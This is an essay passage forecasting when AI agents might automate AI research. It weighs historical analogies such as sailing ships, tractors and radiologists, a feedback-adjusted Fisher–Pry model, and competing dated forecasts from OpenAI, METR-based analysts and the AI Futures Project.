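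An old technology can also improve under pressure from its rival, which delays the crossover. Historians of technology call this the sailing ship effect, after a claim that sailing ships improved more in the fifty years after steamships appeared than in the previous three hundred. Shipbuilders did make large gains in the nineteenth century, with iron hulls, wire rigging and equipment that allowed smaller crews.

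Historians disagree about whether competition from steam caused these gains. Sailing ships may also have improved because trade was growing quickly, iron was getting cheaper, and their owners competed with each other. Many of the improvements came on long routes where steamers weren't yet a serious threat. The evidence for an effect from steam would be stronger if sailing ships had improved fastest on the routes that steamers were about to take, but historians who looked for this pattern have found little sign of it.

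Researchers are unusual in that they can improve by using the technology that competes with them. A sailing ship could use a small steam engine to raise its sails, but it couldn't benefit from most of what made steamers better. A researcher gains from nearly every improvement in agents. These gains make researchers more productive, but protect them from replacement only while a researcher and an agent together do better than the agent alone. Human players working with chess engines eventually lost that advantage.

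### Radiologists

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, are the best-known recent example of workers whom technology did not replace as soon as predicted. Ten years ago, in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten.

The profession has grown instead. In 2025 American training programs offered a record 1,208 radiology positions, 4% more than the year before. Radiologists earned about $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. By 2025 American regulators had cleared hundreds of AI tools for radiology.

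Most of those tools looked for only a few conditions on one kind of scan, and some did worse at hospitals whose scanners or patients differed from those in their training data. Reading scans was also only part of the job, taking up 36% of radiologists' time in one study of three hospitals. The rest went to work such as advising other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. Regulators and insurers usually wanted a doctor to take responsibility for each result. Meanwhile, hospitals ordered more scans.

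Hinton's forecast therefore failed partly because AI didn't reach capability parity across the whole job. That is a good reason not to predict the end of an occupation from success at its most visible task, but it is weaker evidence that people keep their jobs for long after machines can do everything. AI laboratories also don't need a medical license to let an agent run an experiment. Still, planning and judgment might keep AI researchers employed, as advising doctors did for radiologists, especially if cheap experiments greatly increase the number of results that need interpreting.

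### What is new about this replacement

AI improves faster after the crossover than earlier machines did. Tractors roughly doubled in quality over 35 years, so a farmer whose farm was unsuitable for one in 1920 might have had to wait decades for a better model. An agent that fails at a research task today may have a much more capable successor within months. Takeover time depends on how fast the threshold falls compared with how much the tasks differ, so faster improvement shortens it.

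Slow production limited many older technologies. Manufacturers needed four decades to build American farmers more than four million tractors. Once a laboratory has trained a better AI model, however, it can give copies to every researcher on the same day, provided it has enough chips to run them.

Most unusually, AI can help to make better AI. Engineers couldn't use a tractor to design its successor, but laboratories use Claude and Codex to build the next model. A small change to the Fisher–Pry equation illustrates how this might affect the takeover:

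df/dt = b(1 + cf) × f(1 − f).

Here c measures the feedback. If c is zero, the result is the usual curve. If c is 1, progress is twice as fast when AI does all the work as when it does none, and a takeover that would have lasted 12 months lasts 8.3. If c is 9, full automation makes progress ten times as fast, and the same takeover lasts 2.8 months. Some of this feedback may already be part of Anthropic's rate of 0.59 a month, so adding it to that forecast could count it twice.

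The feedback shortens the takeover only if faster research improves AI at the tasks people still do. Agents that speed up coding and mathematics might produce AI that is better at both but no better at choosing good research problems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some evidence of this. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

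Designing useful tests is part of AI research, so this result bears on the forecast. The likely explanation is that laboratories train models by rewarding success, which is easy when a computer can check the answer and hard when nobody knows for months whether a research direction was good. But the result covers only public models at one point in time. Models were also poor at long coding tasks until recently, and a few successful test designs next year would change the forecast considerably.

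Limited computing power can stop the feedback too, even if AI can do every task. Useful ideas become harder to find as research advances. Suppose the first doubling of AI's efficiency takes six months, each doubling takes 1.7 times as much research as the one before, and each also doubles the research labor that a laboratory's chips can provide.

If only labor matters, the next doubling needs 1.7 times as much work but has twice as much labor to do it, so it takes 5.1 months. The one after that takes 4.3 months, and progress keeps speeding up. If experiments matter as much as labor, and the laboratory can't run more of them, doubling the labor makes research only 1.41 times as fast. The next two doublings then take 7.2 and 8.7 months, and progress slows down. Whether feedback leads to an explosion or fades out can therefore depend on a fairly small difference in how much experiments matter.

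A slowdown like this would keep people doing research longer if it prevented models from learning the remaining tasks, but once AI does all the work, it would only slow further improvement in AI.

### Forecasts with dates

OpenAI's March 2028 goal for an automated AI researcher is the most official of the current dates. The company has met the previous goal on its schedule, which was to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

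Meeting one goal on time makes the next more believable, but OpenAI judged its own success and had defined the intern as a system that others direct. The harder step is going from doing well-defined tasks to defining the tasks. A company's goal also differs from a forecast because it guides spending and hiring, and the company may choose an ambitious date to encourage staff or impress investors.

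Mowshowitz gives an earlier date. METR's study of Anthropic found progress about twice as fast as before and no clear bottleneck ahead. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation from this puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, which would be before November 2027. Mowshowitz also lists ways it might not happen. The laboratories could stop or be stopped, the estimates could be wrong, or progress could hit a bottleneck after all.

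The same post quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's automation data and projected that Claude would lead research there by mid-2027, with something close to full automation plausible by the end of that year. My Fisher–Pry line reaches 90% several months earlier. Both are reasonable ways to extend nearly the same data, yet the gap between them is about as long as the period the data covers.

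Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" sometime in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Their methods produce median dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Extrapolating Anthropic's automation levels gives late 2027, while extrapolating staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.

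These forecasters have been unusually open about how much their views change. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. Lifland and colleagues now calculate from METR's report that AI is speeding up progress by that much, which would put reality five months ahead of the scenario.

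The model probably has a flaw, because it gave less than a 4% chance to what then seems to have happened. The forecasters are still working out what is wrong, and their new dates come partly from the same model, after they discarded the runs that didn't match METR's estimate. Still, their predictions were specific enough to check, and frequent revision is sensible when new evidence keeps arriving.

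In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) relies more on a comparison with mathematics to argue that AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Earlier in the year, Patel had thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. Models have since solved hundreds of important mathematical problems, mostly by being very persistent and connecting ideas from different fields.

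Patel thinks these strengths matter even more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas AI laboratories mainly want methods that make models better. Patel's main example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier because many of the ideas already existed. An AI that tried enough combinations of those ideas might have found it.

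The weak point in the comparison is that ideas about training take more computing to check than proofs do. An AI can try thousands of proofs that fail because a computer can check each one with little computing, but every failed idea about training uses up time on scarce chips. Patel's argument is strongest for improvements that show up in small experiments, and nobody knows what share of important improvements do.

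In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel also takes seriously a reader's objection that daily work with AI looks nothing like the forecast. Patel had argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they can't learn on the job as people do. A new researcher is often of little use for the first few months and becomes valuable by learning how the laboratory works. If agents can't learn this way, they may need people to supply that knowledge for some time.

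Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel, 2026). Full automation covers far more than AI research, including physical work that needs capable robots, so a laboratory could automate its own research much sooner without contradicting this forecast. Erdil's more relevant estimate is a 10% to 20% chance that, within three years, better AI will set off rapid and sustained progress without more chips or data. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a feedback loop is still too thin.

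Daniel Kokotajlo, Erdil's opponent in the debate, puts that chance above 50%. He also thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, though it might come in 2028 or 2029. The two disagree mostly about the numbers in the example of successive doublings, especially how well extra research labor can make up for a fixed supply of chips, which existing data can't settle.

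The forecasts for 2027 also rely on much of the same evidence. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report their biggest reason for changing their minds, Mowshowitz was responding to the same report, and Patel cites both METR and Anthropic's index. If METR's estimate of the speedup were closer to 1.3 than 2, which METR said wouldn't surprise it, all of these dates would probably be later. METR studied only Anthropic, so OpenAI's figures provide some separate support, but they measure activity more than progress.

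A superhuman AI researcher might also arrive well before companies stop employing human researchers. Lifland and colleagues define it as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. Suppose a company's human researchers could produce 10 units of research a month alone, its AI could produce 12 alone, and the two could produce 30 together. The company would have passed this point, but dismissing its human researchers would reduce its output by 18 units a month, which is more than the 10 they could produce alone.
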